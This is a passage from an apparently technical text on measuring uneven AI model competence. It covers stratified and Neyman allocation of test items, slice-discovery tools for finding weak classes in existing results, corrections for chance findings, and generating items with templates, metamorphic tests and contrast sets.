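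Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes some of the unevenness in AI models' performance to the gap between simulation and reality, a concept from robotics. Robots can learn to walk in a simulator because a floor stays put, but a hammer moves in the hand, and a grip learned in a slightly inaccurate simulation fails with a real hammer. Programming is like walking because Python follows the same exact rules in training as at work. So is mathematics, now that models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify them. Lee argues that most office work is more like hammering because it involves other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately.

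These explanations overlap, but individual failures can favour one over another. For example, the lack of an automatic check for good design fits Fable 5.1's cluttered chart better than the other two do, since the model had plenty of examples in front of it and the task involved no client or colleague whose reactions a simulator might have got wrong. A more direct test would be to build a practice environment for a weak task, train a model in it, and then measure the model both there and in real work. Improvement in both would mean the missing practice was the problem, while improvement only in the practice environment would support Lee's explanation.

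## Stratified sampling with classes chosen in advance

A random sample may include few or no items from a rare class of inputs. A tester who suspects that a model is weak on such a class can make it a stratum and reserve items for it. The benefit depends on how the tester divides the inputs and how many items each stratum gets, and software researchers have argued about both since the 1980s.

### The chance of finding a failure

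If a model's overall failure rate is θ, then $n$ random items expose at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-\theta)^n.$$

In a stratified test, $n_i$ items come from stratum $i$, where the failure rate is $\theta_i$. The test finds nothing only if every item in every stratum passes, so it exposes at least one failure with probability

$$1-\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

Suppose a stratum holds 1% of inputs, and the model fails on half of the inputs in it and on no others. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, so 100 random items include at least one failure with probability $1-0.995^{100}=0.39$. If the tester reserves ten of the 100 items for the stratum, those ten include at least one failure with probability $1-0.5^{10}=0.999$. Random testing would need almost 1,400 items to reach the same probability.

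The raw score of such a test, about five failures in 100 items, overstates the true failure rate by a factor of ten. Weighting each stratum's failure rate by its share of inputs corrects this, giving 1% × 50% = 0.5%.

### Simulations that found little gain

Early studies suggested that stratifying was hardly worth the trouble. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs fell into 25 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of failing almost always and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. In these simulations, 32 random tests did as well as 25 stratified tests, one per class. Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of classes, the number of tests and the failure rates. Stratified testing was more effective in every variation, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

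One reason is that failures were common in these simulations. The programs failed on about 4% of inputs, so 25 random tests had roughly a 64% chance of finding at least one failure anyway.

The sizes of the classes also matter. If there are $K$ classes of equal size and the model fails every item in one of them, one test per class is certain to find the failure. $K$ random tests miss it with probability $(1-1/K)^K$, which is about 37% when $K$ is large. Hamlet and Taylor showed that this is the largest possible gap between the two methods when the classes are equally likely and each gets one test.

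Stratified sampling has a large advantage if the failing class is rare. If the class holds 0.1% of inputs and is one of 25 strata, one test per stratum finds it every time, but 25 random tests find it only 2.5% of the time. Hamlet and Taylor saw this effect when they simulated 24 "hidden" classes and one exposed class. When the overall failure rate was low, stratified testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was better if that chance was 0.1%.

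They concluded that stratified testing gains its advantage only from extra sampling where failures are likely. Whether the classes were homogeneous mattered much less. When they let the failure rates of the bad hidden classes range from 20% to 100%, instead of 90% to 100%, stratified testing lost at most 22% of its effectiveness. A rough guess at where a model is weak is therefore more useful to a tester than a division of all inputs into uniform classes.

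### Safe and risky allocations

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) replaced the simulations with mathematical analysis. According to the review of the debate in *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), this analysis showed that stratified testing can be much better or many times worse than random testing, depending on whether some class has a high concentration of failures.

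Stratified sampling can do worse than random sampling. Suppose there are 100 classes, with one test drawn from each. Ninety-nine of them are tiny, hold 1% of inputs between them and contain no failures, while the model fails on 1% of the inputs in the one large class. The stratified test finds a failure 1% of the time, because only one of its 100 tests comes from the large class. A hundred tests drawn at random from all inputs would find at least one failure 63% of the time.

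Weyuker and Jeng also found a case in which stratified testing is never worse, namely when all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended this to classes of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. The result follows from a familiar fact about averages. If class $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of inputs, then

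$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{p_i}\;\le\;\sum_i p_i(1-\theta_i)=1-\theta.$$

The right side is the chance that one random item passes, which is the ordinary weighted average of the classes' pass rates. The left side is the geometric average of the same rates. Raising each side to the power $n$ gives the chance that a test of $n$ items finds no failures, with proportional allocation on the left and random testing on the right. A geometric average is never larger than an ordinary one, so the proportional test is never more likely than the random one to miss every failure. The two are equal only if all classes have the same failure rate.

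A random sample sometimes takes too many items from a weak class and sometimes too few. The loss from taking too few is greater than the gain from taking too many, because after the first failure in a class, finding another adds little. Proportional allocation removes this variation.

The gain can be small. In the opening example, the 1% stratum gets one of the 100 items, and the chance of finding a failure rises from 39% to 50%, still far below 99.9%. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on published programs with planted errors, in which the experimenters divided the inputs into equal parts and ran one test from each. This improved on random testing by 7.5% on average, and results ranged from no significant gain to 27%.

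Chen and colleagues also report a proof that no other allocation is safe wherever the failures are. Any other allocation gives some class less than its share, and all the failures might be in that class. Reserving ten items for a 1% stratum is therefore a risk, but often a small one. If the stratum has no failures and the model fails on 0.5% of everything else, the chance of finding a failure drops from 39% to 36%. If the tester's suspicion is right, the chance rises to 99.9%.

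Proportional shares are rarely whole numbers. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) gives the example of ten tests for two classes that hold 64% and 36% of inputs. The exact shares are 6.4 and 3.6, so the tester must choose between six and four or seven and three. Chan, Chen and Tse proved that it is better to round up the share of the class with the higher failure rate. The tester needs to know only which class that is, and can guess it from the complexity of the task or from the failures of earlier versions.

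When some classes are small, Chen and colleagues recommend giving every class one test and then adding tests one at a time, each to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. With 20 tests and classes that hold 90%, 9% and 1% of inputs, the classes get 17, 2 and 1 tests. A tester can stop or continue at any point without redoing the allocation.

The allocation also affects what can be concluded when a model passes every item. Suppose the model in the 100-class example fails on 10% of the large class. One test per class would find no failures 90% of the time, so 100 passes wouldn't justify the 3% limit that the rule of three gives for random items. With proportional allocation the limit holds, because the test is at least as likely as a random one to expose a failure. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) defended stratified testing on statistical grounds in *A Statistical Assessment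 of Some Software Testing Strategies* and called some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency incorrect.

### The cost of each test

These comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but stratified tests often cost more because somebody has to work out the classes. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, gave stratified testing every other advantage. In their model the classes are perfectly homogeneous and the tester tries each one exactly once, but each test takes $c$ times as long as a random one. They asked which method would sooner reach classes that together hold a share $x$ of all inputs, and proved that random testing wins if $c$ is more than about

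$$\frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}.$$

For 90% of inputs, the limit is 4.1. It is lower still if all the classes are the same size, at about 2.6.

Random tests do well at first because most of them land in new classes. With 100 equal classes and stratified tests that each take twice as long as a random one, random testing has covered 55% of inputs by the time stratified testing has covered 40%. Later, more random tests land in classes already tested, and both methods reach 80% coverage at the same time. Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching to stratified ones when stratified tests would reach more new classes in the same time.

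For language models, the extra cost depends on where the items come from. A program that generates sums can produce one with a long carry chain as easily as any other. If the items are real questions from users, the tester has to look through about 1,000 of them to find ten from a stratum that makes up 1% of them. Running the model on all 1,000 would include those ten anyway, so stratifying saves money only if sorting a question costs much less than running the model on it and grading the answer.

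### Allocations for different aims

When everyone expects a model to fail somewhere, a tester is more likely to want to estimate its average performance precisely, get some assurance about every stratum, or identify the worst stratum than to find a single failure. The best allocation of test items across strata is different for each of these goals.

For a precise average, the tester should put more items where results vary. This is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If stratum $i$ holds a share $W_i$ of inputs, the number of items is

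$$n_i\propto W_i\sqrt{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}.$$

The square root is largest when half the items fail and zero when all or none of them do. Here is how three allocations would divide 300 items between strata for a bank's chatbot:

| Stratum | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 90% | 1% | 270 | 200 | 100 |
| Fee calculations | 9% | 50% | 27 | 100 | 100 |
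| Foreign refunds | 1% | 100% | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Standard error of the average | | | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |

A random sample of 300 items would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and matching the precision of Neyman allocation would take a random sample of about 1,000. But Neyman allocation assigns no items to foreign refunds, where the chatbot always fails. This makes sense for estimating an average, because if the tester already knows that every foreign refund question fails, testing another wouldn't improve the estimate. It is useless, though, for discovering that foreign refunds are a problem.

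To be confident about every stratum, the tester needs a minimum number of items from each, however rare the stratum is. If 59 random items from a stratum all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. If 59 items pass in every stratum, the tester can be equally confident that all the failure rates are below 5%. Having more strata doesn't increase the number of items needed in each, because any stratum with a failure rate of 5% or more would produce at least one failure in its 59 items at least 95% of the time.

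The total number of items still grows with the number of strata, and so does the chance that a good model fails at least one item. With 22 strata the test has 1,298 items, and a model that fails on only 0.1% of inputs in each stratum would pass every item only 27% of the time. After a failure, the tester needs more items from that stratum to show that the model's failure rate there is below 5%.

The worst stratum is harder to measure because luck affects which one looks worst. Suppose a model has a failure rate of 10% in each of 20 strata, and the tester tries ten items in each. There is a 77% chance that at least one stratum will show three or more failures, and the tester may wrongly report a weak class with a failure rate of 30% or more. A sensible plan is to begin with equal numbers of items, pick the few strata with the worst results, and test those again with fresh items. Only the fresh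 items give a fair estimate, because bad luck on the original items affected which strata were picked.

*An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems* (Zualkernan and Lin, 1993) showed how these aims can conflict. Expert systems were programs that imitated specialists, for instance in diagnosing infections. The study simulated tests of them with many combinations of class size and failure rate. Allocating tests to classes in proportion to the number of failures in each found up to 47% more failures than random testing but 12% fewer of the classes that had failures, because most tests went to large classes with high failure rates and too few went to small ones. Giving every class the same number of tests found no more failures than random testing but up to 11% more of the faulty classes. For mapping patchy competence, the number of faulty classes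 found is the better measure.

### How a pilot can starve a stratum

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, so testers usually estimate them from a small pilot. This is a problem when the model passes every pilot item in a stratum. The estimated failure rate is then zero, so the square root in the formula is also zero and the stratum gets no more items.

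Suppose a stratum's true failure rate is 10% and the pilot has ten items. The model passes all ten 35% of the time, and the tester then records a failure rate of 0%. If the model fails at least one, the tester adds, say, 90 more items and gets a reasonable estimate. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 6.9% instead of 10%, because the extra items bring down estimates that started too high, but the tester never adds items to correct the estimates of 0%.

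A pilot is especially likely to miss failures when the model is patchy. If the model fails on every item in a region that makes up 5% of a stratum, a pilot of 20 items misses the region 36% of the time. A pilot with no failures could mean that the model handles the whole stratum correctly or that it always fails on a small region, and Neyman allocation assigns no more items in either case.

One remedy is to guarantee every stratum a minimum number of further items. Another is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each stratum's pilot results before calculating its share of the further items. A stratum with ten passes and no failures is then treated as having one failure in 12, and it gets a little over half as many items as an equally large stratum with a failure rate of 50%. The final score should leave out the imaginary results.

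### Choosing the strata

No allocation of test items can compensate for strata that are unrelated to the failures. The base-11 Collatz model illustrates this because its accuracy is close to 0% or 100% in each of eight equally common classes, defined by the remainder when the starting number is divided by 16.

Suppose a tester has 160 items and puts 20 in each of the eight classes. The model will pass nearly all the items in the three classes it has learned and fail nearly all the items in the other five, so the tester can tell, for every class, whether the model has learned it.

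Now suppose the tester divides the numbers by size into eight bands and again puts 20 items in each. As with sorting by last digit, the true accuracy is about 37% in every band. The measured accuracies will vary by chance, and the highest and lowest will typically be about 30 percentage points apart. A tester could easily mistake this gap for evidence that the model is better at numbers of a certain size.

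The choice of strata also affects how precisely the tester can estimate the model's overall accuracy. With strata based on remainders, the standard error is about 0.6 points. With strata based on size, it is 3.8 points, the same as with 160 random items. A tester using size-based strata would need about 40 times as many items to reach a standard error of 0.6 points.

Strata can match the pattern of a model's failures only in part. If the tester uses remainders on division by 8, each stratum combines two of the original classes. Accuracy is near 0% or 100% in three of the four strata, but about 48% for numbers that leave a remainder of 3, because the model succeeds on one of the two classes and fails on the other. A middling score is a reason to divide the stratum again, but it doesn't prove that the stratum contains hidden classes, since a model could also fail on scattered inputs.

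A score near 100% doesn't rule out a small class of inputs on which the model always fails. If such a class makes up 0.1% of all inputs and lies inside a stratum that holds 10%, it makes up 1% of that stratum, and a sample of ten items from the stratum has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Stratifying gives its full benefit only when a stratum closely matches the failing class.

Poorly chosen strata do little harm if the tester allocates items in proportion to each stratum's size, since the test is then at least as likely as a random one to find a failure. The main risks are oversampling strata that turn out to be irrelevant and treating uniform scores across strata as evidence of uniform competence. To reduce the second risk, a tester can re-sort the items the model has already answered in several ways, such as by magnitude, last digit and remainder.

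A tester would think to group numbers by their remainder on division by 16 only after learning something about the Collatz calculation or studying the model's mistakes. For ordinary language tasks, testers usually group items by subject and type of skill. These classes are convenient, but they may be as irrelevant to the failures as the size of a number is in the Collatz task.

### Stratified evaluations of language models

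The largest recent example uses strata of this conventional kind. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, evaluated 304 models on Chinese-language tasks, including medicine, law, finance and reasoning. The benchmark has 207,843 items according to the study, although the breakdown by subject and skill adds up to only 175,971. The strata are 22 dimensions of ability. For each model, the system runs a pilot on 5% of the items in every stratum and then uses a version of Neyman allocation that also takes account of cost:

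$$n_i\propto\frac{W_iS_i}{\sqrt{c_i}},$$

where $S_i$ is the standard deviation of scores in the stratum and $c_i$ is the cost of one item. It stops sampling a stratum when the confidence interval for its score is narrow enough.

Fang and colleagues report that this cut the cost of evaluating all the models by 70%, from $69,000 to $20,700. They also ran 50 of the models on every item, and the rankings from the shortened test correlated at 0.96 with those from the full test.

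The saving is relative to an estimated cost of $230 per model for running every item, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from stratifying. If every item cost the same, a random 30% of the benchmark would also save 70%. That sample would contain about 62,000 items and measure a model's overall pass rate with a standard error of at most 0.2 percentage points. A fairer comparison would be to give random sampling and Neyman allocation the same budget and see which came closer to the full results.

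A high correlation between rankings is also weak evidence about failure regions, because missing a small one would hardly change a model's score. The pilots are fairly large, since an average stratum has about 9,400 items and its pilot contains about 470. A pilot with no failures therefore limits the failure rate to about 0.6%. But a pilot of this size has a 62% chance of missing a class that makes up 0.1% of the stratum, and the allocation rule would then draw few or no further items from the stratum. The stopping rule may prevent this if Fang and colleagues require a narrow enough interval, because their bound for the rule depends on how many items the system has tried, not on how many passed.

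The separate scores for each stratum were arguably more useful than the saving. The average correlation between two dimensions was only 0.26, so a model's score in one weakly predicted its score in another. When Fang and colleagues changed the weights to favour general, professional or reasoning tasks, models moved by an average of 11.4 places in the rankings. The average move was 10.8 places for the 50 models with full results, so sampling error explains little of the movement.

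Stratifying can also reduce the cost of grading, which often exceeds the cost of running the model when answers are open-ended. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, consider studies in which a language model grades every essay and people grade only a sample. The researchers correct the model's average grade for all the essays by the average difference between human and model grades in the sample.

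Suppose the model gives long essays one point too many and grades short ones correctly. If humans check a random sample, the proportion of long essays in it will vary by chance, and so will the correction calculated from it. If the researchers instead sample long and short essays separately and weight the results by how common each kind is, a few checks of each are enough. Mozer and colleagues proved that the gain from stratifying depends on how much the model's average grading error differs between strata, not on whether the essays within a stratum are of similar quality.

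They recommend more human checks in strata where the grading errors vary more, which is Neyman allocation applied to the grader. The strata can be based on the model's own grades, which the researchers have before anyone reads an essay. In simulations, stratifying consistently improved precision when the model's errors followed a pattern. The same approach would suit a benchmark in which one language model grades another's answers, with strata for the kinds of answer the grader is most likely to misjudge.

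## Finding weak classes in results already collected

A tester often has thousands of items, with the model's answer and a score for each, but no list of the classes that matter, which stratified sampling requires. The tester can still look for weak classes by checking whether the failed items have something in common. This requires no new runs of the model and can find classes nobody expected, but it can also find classes that look weak only by chance.

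### Hidden strata in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues used the term *hidden stratification* for data that contains unrecognized subsets of cases, on which a model may do much worse than its average. Their clearest example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment.

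The researchers then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients already being treated, rather than the untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

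The test set contained plenty of untreated cases, but they weren't labeled as untreated. Experts can try to label every subclass in advance, but they will miss those they don't think of. Reading through the failures works only if the auditor recognizes the pattern. The researchers also tried a standard clustering program, which sorted the collapsed-lung images into groups. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few, so a person comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same program barely separated the known subclasses.

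Hospital records aren't enough to find every weak class either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about each image.

### From failures to a tested description

Programs for finding slices usually represent each item as a list of numbers, group the items so that failures concentrate in some of the groups, and describe those groups in words. Someone then has to test the descriptions on new items.

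*Domino*, a program by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), does this for image classifiers. It represents each image by its embedding from CLIP, a separate network that gives similar embeddings to a picture and to words that describe it. It then looks for groups of images with similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction, so each group tends to contain one kind of mistake. To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for that kind of object, and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result. Without the subtraction, a group of misclassified birds might just get the description "bird".

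The researchers tried Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew the weak slice. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warned that such tools could give people a false sense of security, and Domino did miss the slice in nearly two thirds of the cases.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) checked whether people could draw correct conclusions from such groups. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors. The students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average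 for that object.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. When three students saw the same group from Domino or PlaneSpot, all three gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

A convincing group was no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the programs select for errors. A group might contain every photograph of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. The fresh sample therefore has to include every item that fits the description,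 whether or not it resembles the original failures.

### What to group by

A program can find a slice only if its representation of the items captures what those in the slice have in common. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings worked better than the classifier's own internal activations, though the gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue like the chest drain. A classifier that uses such a clue has to represent it internally. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training also teaches networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label. Grouping by embeddings may therefore miss failures caused by subtle differences in how an image was taken.

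When a separate network describes the groups, its description may have little to do with why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by studying classifiers that first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then use only those concepts to reach a diagnosis. It groups errors by the concepts that the classifier got wrong. This ties the explanation to how the classifier reached its diagnosis, but few networks work this way.

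Testers of language models can group questions by the skill they require. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write down the skill behind each question. A program groups similar skills and keeps dividing the groups until it has a tree with single questions at the ends. A language model then names each branch. Starting at the top, the program tests whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a weak branch only if all the sufficiently large branches directly below it are also weak. So if a model does badly at algebra only because of abstract algebra, the program moves down to abstract algebra instead of reporting algebra as a whole.

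On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right on combinations and arrangements and 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. Geometry with trigonometry is therefore a weak area, but not one where the model is almost certain to fail. A tree of skills would also be useless for the Collatz models, because every starting number requires the same skill.

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, grouped questions mainly by which models failed them. He used the results of 18 models on 1,253 hard questions from six benchmarks and obtained 25 groups, most of which mixed questions from different benchmarks. To test whether the groups would help with a new model, he left out one model at a time, formed groups from the other 17 models' results, and used them to choose questions for the one left out. With 50 questions, the estimated order of its weaknesses had a rank correlation of 0.81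 with the true order (1 means identical), compared with 0.34 for random questions and 0.64 for sampling by benchmark. With 500 questions, the advantage disappeared. More than half of the pass-or-fail records were missing, and Saban filled them in with averages. Groups formed this way can't isolate a class that only the new model fails.

The answer format each item requires is also worth recording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by nearly half to 25.14 after further training. When the researchers examined the results by answer format, they saw that the model, which had seemed worse at reasoning, often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. The further training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop, and restoring it raised the score to 66.44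 without any change to the training data.

### Gaps in the model and gaps in the benchmark

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used features from inside the model. They relied on a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that breaks down a model's internal state into a few active "concepts" from a dictionary of thousands. Another program gives each concept a label in words. If concept $c$ has average strength $s_{c,i}$ on item $i$, and the model scores $m_i$ on that item, the model's score for the concept is the weighted average

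$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}.$$

If a concept is active on only two items, with strength 0.8 on one the model fails and 0.2 on one it passes, its score is 0.2. A concept with a score close to zero is a *model gap*.

The researchers also measured how strongly each concept appears in a benchmark compared with the average concept. A concept that hardly appears is a *benchmark gap*. Unlike a model gap, which suggests that the model fails on a concept, a benchmark gap means that the results contain almost no evidence either way.

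They applied the method to five open models and a main set of ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts were missing from all ten, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". All but one of the benchmarks lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Many of these gaps are harmless, since a mathematics benchmark doesn't need questions about football. But AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, had nothing on the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence, which seems central to its purpose.

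The model gaps are less convincing. Llama did worst on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, and the scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the items. But any two of these repeats share about 80% of their items, so they can't replace a test on new ones. The researchers also compared their results with AutoDetect, which uses language models to write and grade questions in 116 categories. Their method flagged 42 of the 43 categories in which AutoDetect had found Llama weak, but it also flagged all 73 others, so the agreement means little. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly only because it tends to appear in hard questions.

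### Extending a slice from a few examples

A tester may already suspect what kind of item a model gets wrong. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because the model treats cold places as northern ones. To find more cases, a program picks an item and asks a person whether it belongs to the same slice, or group of related errors. It uses the answer to retrain a small classifier that recognizes the slice, then picks another item, often the one whose classification is least certain.

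They tested this on online comments from a toxic-language detection data set. The program's input for each comment was either the raw internal state of Llama 3.1 8B or sparse-autoencoder features. For a slice defined by readers' "disagree" reactions, the best classifier used raw states and reached 85.8% accuracy after a person had labelled 250 of 12,504 comments. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with sparse features and 1,000 labels, compared with 81.0% with raw states and 3,500 labels. Asking the person to label comments the classifier was unsure about worked better than choosing comments at random.

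The study used slices that people had already defined, so it shows how little effort it takes to extend a known slice but doesn't test how well the method finds an unknown one. The accuracies are also hard to interpret without the size of the slice. If a fifth of comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%.

### Slices produced by chance

Luck can make even one of 20 strata look weak, and these methods often compare far more groups than that. Suppose a model fails on 10% of items everywhere, so that it has no weak classes at all. A tester divides the results into 1,000 candidate slices of 20 items each, without looking at the scores. The number of failures in a slice follows a binomial distribution, which gives these averages:

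| Failures in the slice | Apparent failure rate | Expected number of slices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 25% or more | 43 |
| 6 or more | 30% or more | 11 |
| 7 or more | 35% or more | 2.4 |
| 8 or more | 40% or more | 0.4 |

There is about a 90% chance that at least one slice will have an apparent failure rate of 35% or more, and somebody will probably find a plausible explanation for it. The expected numbers are the same if the slices overlap, but they are higher if the program uses the scores to form the slices, because it can then group unrelated failures together.

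In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched five tables of data, including census and credit records, for slices on which a classifier did badly. A slice was a group of records that shared certain attributes, such as a particular sex and marital status. When they ranked slices of at least 20 records by the drop in AUC alone, the top five for each table averaged between 22 and 29 records. Only one of these 25 slices passed a significance test on separate data, though some of the others may have been real weaknesses that were too small to confirm.

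The researchers then changed the ranking to favour larger slices with a more even mix of correct labels. Between 22 and 99 of the top 100 slices now passed on each of the four larger tables, but none did on the smallest, which had 690 records.

### Confirming a slice

The simplest protection is to search one part of the results and test the findings on another. In the example with 1,000 slices, about 11 would have six or more failures. If the tester draws 20 fresh items for each of these, there is about a 12% chance that any of them will again have six or more.

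The tester can also demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes two common standards. The stricter one limits the chance of reporting even one false slice. To keep that chance below 5% with 1,000 slices, a tester using the Bonferroni method reports a slice only if its result would occur by luck less than once in 20,000 times. In the example, this means at least ten failures out of 20. A slice with a true failure rate of 40% would have that many failures only about a quarter of the time.

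The more lenient standard limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false slices among those reported. With a 5% limit, a tester who reports 40 slices should expect at most about two to be false. Siegl and colleagues use a version that remains valid when slices overlap. These corrections usually require the total number of comparisons in advance, which a tester who is still exploring may not know. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) therefore gives the search a limited allowance for error. Each test uses part of it, and each slice that passes adds to it.

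When competence is patchy, correcting for the number of slices tested makes weak classes only slightly harder to detect. If a model fails on 10% of items overall, all five items in a slice would fail by luck only once in 100,000 times, which is rare enough to pass even the Bonferroni standard. This holds only if the slice was defined before anyone looked at the scores, since any five failures can be grouped into a slice afterwards. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests, but Zeng and colleagues checked its findings on separate questions, and accuracy in the weak branches was generally below the threshold there too.

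### Regions with no items

Analyzing existing results cannot reveal a failure region that no test item came from. Bhatia's 3,000 random boards almost certainly included none that were nearly solved, so no method of grouping them could have exposed the weakness on such boards. A region with only one or two items is almost as hard to find.

A search for benchmark gaps can partly make up for this, because its list of concepts comes from the model and not from the test items. It can show that a benchmark contains nothing about regulatory compliance, for example, but not whether the model would fail there. It also can't detect a missing class if the list has no concept for it. Either way, the tester needs new items, written to a plan or by a program that searches for failures.

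## Generating test items from the structure of the task

When no existing item comes from a failure region, the tester has to write some. The rules of the task help because they determine which changes to an item should alter the answer and which should not. A tester who knows the rules can generate thousands of items with known answers, or choose a handful that between them combine all the properties likely to matter.

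### Templates

A *template* is a test item with blanks, plus a formula for the answer. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, show one about cooking. A woman can peel $a$ shrimps a minute and sauté $b$ shrimps in $t$ minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté $n$ shrimps? The answer is

$$\frac{n}{a}+\frac{n}{b}\,t.$$

If she peels 8 a minute, sautés 40 in 7 minutes and has 120 to cook, she needs 15 minutes to peel and 21 to sauté, or 36 in all. The template also lists the values allowed in each blank and requires $a$ and $b$ to divide $n$, so that she never cooks a fraction of a batch. These rules allow 2,096 different sets of numbers, not counting changes to the name or the food.

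Every version of the problem needs the same steps, so if a model reliably solves one and reliably fails another, the cause must be the numbers or the wording. But a tester learns nothing from these versions about how the model does on problems that need different steps.

### Metamorphic tests

A *metamorphic test* checks a relation between two answers, so the tester can use it without knowing the correct answer to either question. For example, the tester asks a model for 555,555 + 123,456 and then for 123,456 + 555,555. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Software testers have used the idea since the 1990s for programs whose correct output is hard to work out.

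Swapping the numbers is a good way to catch misalignment errors. Bie and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, though not GPT-5, nearly always shifted the second number to the right relative to the first. A model that shifts it by one place will answer 5,679,006 to the first question and 1,790,115 to the second.

The share of pairs that disagree can even give an estimate of the error rate. Suppose a model gets each sum wrong with probability $e$, independently, and two wrong answers almost never match. The share of pairs that disagree is then

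$$d = 1-(1-e)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = 1-\sqrt{1-d}.$$

If 19% of pairs disagree, the model gets about 10% of sums wrong.

This estimate fails when a model makes the same mistake both times. Charton's base-10 model gives the same answer to all pairs of numbers with the same greatest common divisor. Swapping the numbers doesn't change the divisor, so the model would pass every swap test, including those on pairs it always gets wrong. Tripling both numbers exposes the problem, because the answer should triple too. The model correctly answers 4 for 8 and 12, but it also answers 4 for 24 and 36, where the correct answer is 12. Using several relations is therefore worthwhile.

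### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* pairs an item with a version that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday. If five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, he has 190. If he threw five away because they were rotten, he has 185. A model that always subtracts such numbers, or always ignores them, gets only one of the two versions right.

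The tester should therefore count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always says yes gets half the items right but none of the pairs. The models that gave one fixed answer about odd and even strings would have failed this test, because adding a 1 to a string changes the right answer.

Contrast sets and CheckList both date from 2020. CheckList gave testers templates and relations for checking language software such as sentiment classifiers. One such relation is that changing the destination city in an airline review shouldn't change the classifier's output. Both methods exposed errors in models that had done well on ordinary benchmarks.

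### Covering every pair of factors

A *factor* is a property of an item that the tester can set to one of a few values. Ten factors with two values each have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. If failures depend on only one or two factors at a time, the tester doesn't need all of these. It is enough that for any two factors, each of the four combinations of their values appears in some item. Six items can do this:

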